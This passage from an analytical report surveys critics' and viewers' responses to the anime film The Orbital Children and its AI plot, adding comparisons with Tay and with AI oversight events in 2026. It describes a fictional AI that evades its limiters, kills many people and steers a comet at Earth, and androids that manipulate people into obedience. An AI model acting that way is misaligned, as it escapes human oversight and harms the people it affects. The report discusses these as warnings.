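Most reviewers who had complaints objected to the second half, where the AI plot takes over. Dupree and Thomas expected viewers to struggle with the turn, because it comes fast and much of the explanation comes from Nasa Houston, an untrustworthy character. One of them found the second half messy at first but more coherent on reflection. Sánchez had nearly the opposite complaint, that the story grips only in the last three episodes and that the slow pace before then makes the two halves feel like different series. Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* was also mixed, and its reviewer often got lost in the technical jargon.

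Viewers had similar trouble. One on Rotten Tomatoes in August 2022 enjoyed watching the children get by on their wits, but felt that they lost control of events around the climax. Sonicsenryaku, a commenter at Lost in Anime, thought Touya's refusal to let Konoha die would have had more force if the film had spent longer on their friendship. These complaints about storytelling also affect the film's case about AI, because Second Seven changes its mind in the part viewers found hardest to follow. A viewer who is lost at that point has to accept the change without understanding the reasons for it.

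Dupree and Jing called the final twist ludicrous and almost comical, but argued that it ties the story together, partly because it explains Houston's contradictory behaviour. The twist also adds a logical problem. They credited the children with preventing mass death by teaching the AI empathy, but also credited Seven with a plan that never involved mass death. Both can be true only if Seven also planned for the children to teach the AI. It would have had to expect its copy to fall into John Doe's hands, learn the wrong things and need two fourteen-year-olds to correct it.

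Sonicsenryaku noticed the gap and left open whether Seven meant to give humanity a future from the start or came to value individuals because Touya wouldn't give up on Konoha. If Seven meant to from the start, the children were lucky that the AI was already on their side, and their arguments hardly mattered. The second reading is much more encouraging for anyone who has to deal with such an AI, because Seven changed its dangerous aims when it met someone who disagreed.

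### Showing an AI the whole internet

Sánchez and Motamayor both quoted the same argument from the debate aboard the station over connecting Second Seven to the internet. A character asks whether children who see only edited information will grow up to be good, and whether those who see the world unedited will grow up to be bad. Sánchez approved of applying this to AI because she thinks children are smarter than adults assume and that the truth matters more than protecting them from it. Motamayor read the scene as a defence of the internet as an unfiltered source, good and bad, and compared its optimism to director Mamoru Hosoda's films.

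Neither of them addressed whether something true of children is also true of an AI. A child who reads something vile online usually has years to make sense of it, and other people to help. Second Seven is already steering a comet towards the Earth, so if it learns the wrong lesson from the internet, nobody will have time to correct it.

Dupree and Thomas were more sceptical. One of them expected that a real AI shown the internet would "just become incredibly racist like the Microsoft bot", presumably Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist messages. The same writer doubted that the internet shows humanity as a whole, because it over-represents the people who spend the most time on it. This second objection is stronger because the film contrasts John Doe's narrow selection with the full record. If the full record is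 also a selection, Second Seven has only replaced a narrow selection with a broader one.

Tay is a less clear counterexample than it seems. A group of users set out to corrupt it and fed it much of what it repeated, so it resembles Second Seven under John Doe's influence at least as much as Second Seven after the connection. Tay supports the film's claim that an AI can go wrong by learning from a few malicious people, but gives no reason to think that opening the AI to everyone will fix it. Even so, Dupree and Thomas accepted the lesson that children with the tools to judge can handle more than adults think.

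An undated blog review, Ogiue Maniax's *Not a Circle, but a Sphere of ’Em*, also reads the film as mainly about whether fearful adults shield the young too much. The blogger admits to that fear but concludes that adults can't truly control how children think, so they do better to foster learning. This advice is sensible for parents but alarming when applied to AI, because the film's limiters are meant to prevent a mind that nobody can control.

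### Criticism after November 2022

The first substantial piece after ChatGPT's release appeared seven weeks later, on 20 January 2023. In *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You*, written for Anime News Network, Cormack (2023) surveyed sixty years of anime and argued that its AIs are often friendlier than Hollywood's. He began with the murderous machines of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and ended with *The Orbital Children*. His contrast between anime and Hollywood is similar to the one in the headline of Iso's Gadget Tsushin interview, about Hollywood wishing for an AI revolt, but he doesn't cite that interview.

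Cormack described the film as a treatise on "a godlike, omniscient AI" and how it might view humanity. He compared it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which powerful aliens oversee humanity's transformation, and Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which has both helpful and lethal superintelligences. He also thought the film was much less cynical than *Sayer*, a dystopian podcast about a powerful AI with plans for humanity. Seven is an odd choice for a survey of non-threatening AI, given how many people it killed, and Cormack seems to have judged it by how the story ends. He doesn't mention ChatGPT, and may have drafted the piece before many people had tried it.

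The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction last updated its entry on the film on 19 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but some of the text may come from earlier versions. The entry's author considers the film optimistic and technophilic despite its reservations about capitalism, and thinks Seven clearly planned everything. The author sees three moral questions in the story: whether adults should filter what children learn, whether the greater good can justify terrible deeds, and whether self-sacrifice for a cause is admirable. In the author's reading, the film's answer to all three is no. The third answer is hard to reconcile with Dark-Bright, which burns up with the station to save everyone else. The entry's complaint is the same as in 2022, that the drama of the resolution isn't fully engaging.

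A manga version by Gaku Tanigaki ran on a website run by the publisher Shueisha from May 2023 to February 2024. Since all of it appeared after ChatGPT, its reviews might show whether critics' emphasis had changed, but no review that discusses its AI has been found.

The closest thing to an updated reading is a viewer's comment on Rotten Tomatoes from May 2024, which describes the film's technology and scenarios as "becoming more and more real". The viewer doesn't specify which technology, so the comment may refer to the film's private space stations or wearable computers rather than its AI. In June 2024, another viewer wrote there in Chinese that the theme is people, humanity and AI each leaving their own cradle, which puts AI on an equal footing with the other two.

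In the latest review found, *The Orbital Children* (UK Anime Network, November 2025), Locksley gave the film nine out of ten and called the ending very satisfying. He treated Seven as a warning and compared it to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the 1968 film *2001*, even though hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week by then.

None of these later pieces mentions ChatGPT, and their judgements are much like those of 2022. The only comparison with a real chatbot, the one to Tay, was made ten months before ChatGPT's release. There are too few later pieces to show that viewers in general saw the film the same way after ChatGPT, and people who write about anime for fans tend to compare films with other films. A Japanese-language search for Iso's name together with ChatGPT and generative AI found no statement by him on either, though a single search could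 easily have missed one.

### The premise beside the events of 2026

Neither the critics nor Iso compare the film with the events of 2026, so the comparisons here are this report's own. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His proposal resembles UN2.1 in involving the United Nations, but he was asking governments to agree, whereas UN2.1 already has compulsory limiters, nuclear weapons and officers who make arrests. A framework for managing risks also would not have to limit how intelligent an AI may become. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors before it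 announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). Those cases raise doubts about Iso's confidence that children will find their own uses for new products, though he predicted surprising uses, not safe ones. The children in his film also use their drones as tools in an emergency, with friends beside them, while a companion chatbot offers the relationship itself. *Beatless*, a series in Cormack's survey, is closer to the chatbot cases because its attractive androids "hack" people into loving them, buying things and doing as they are told.
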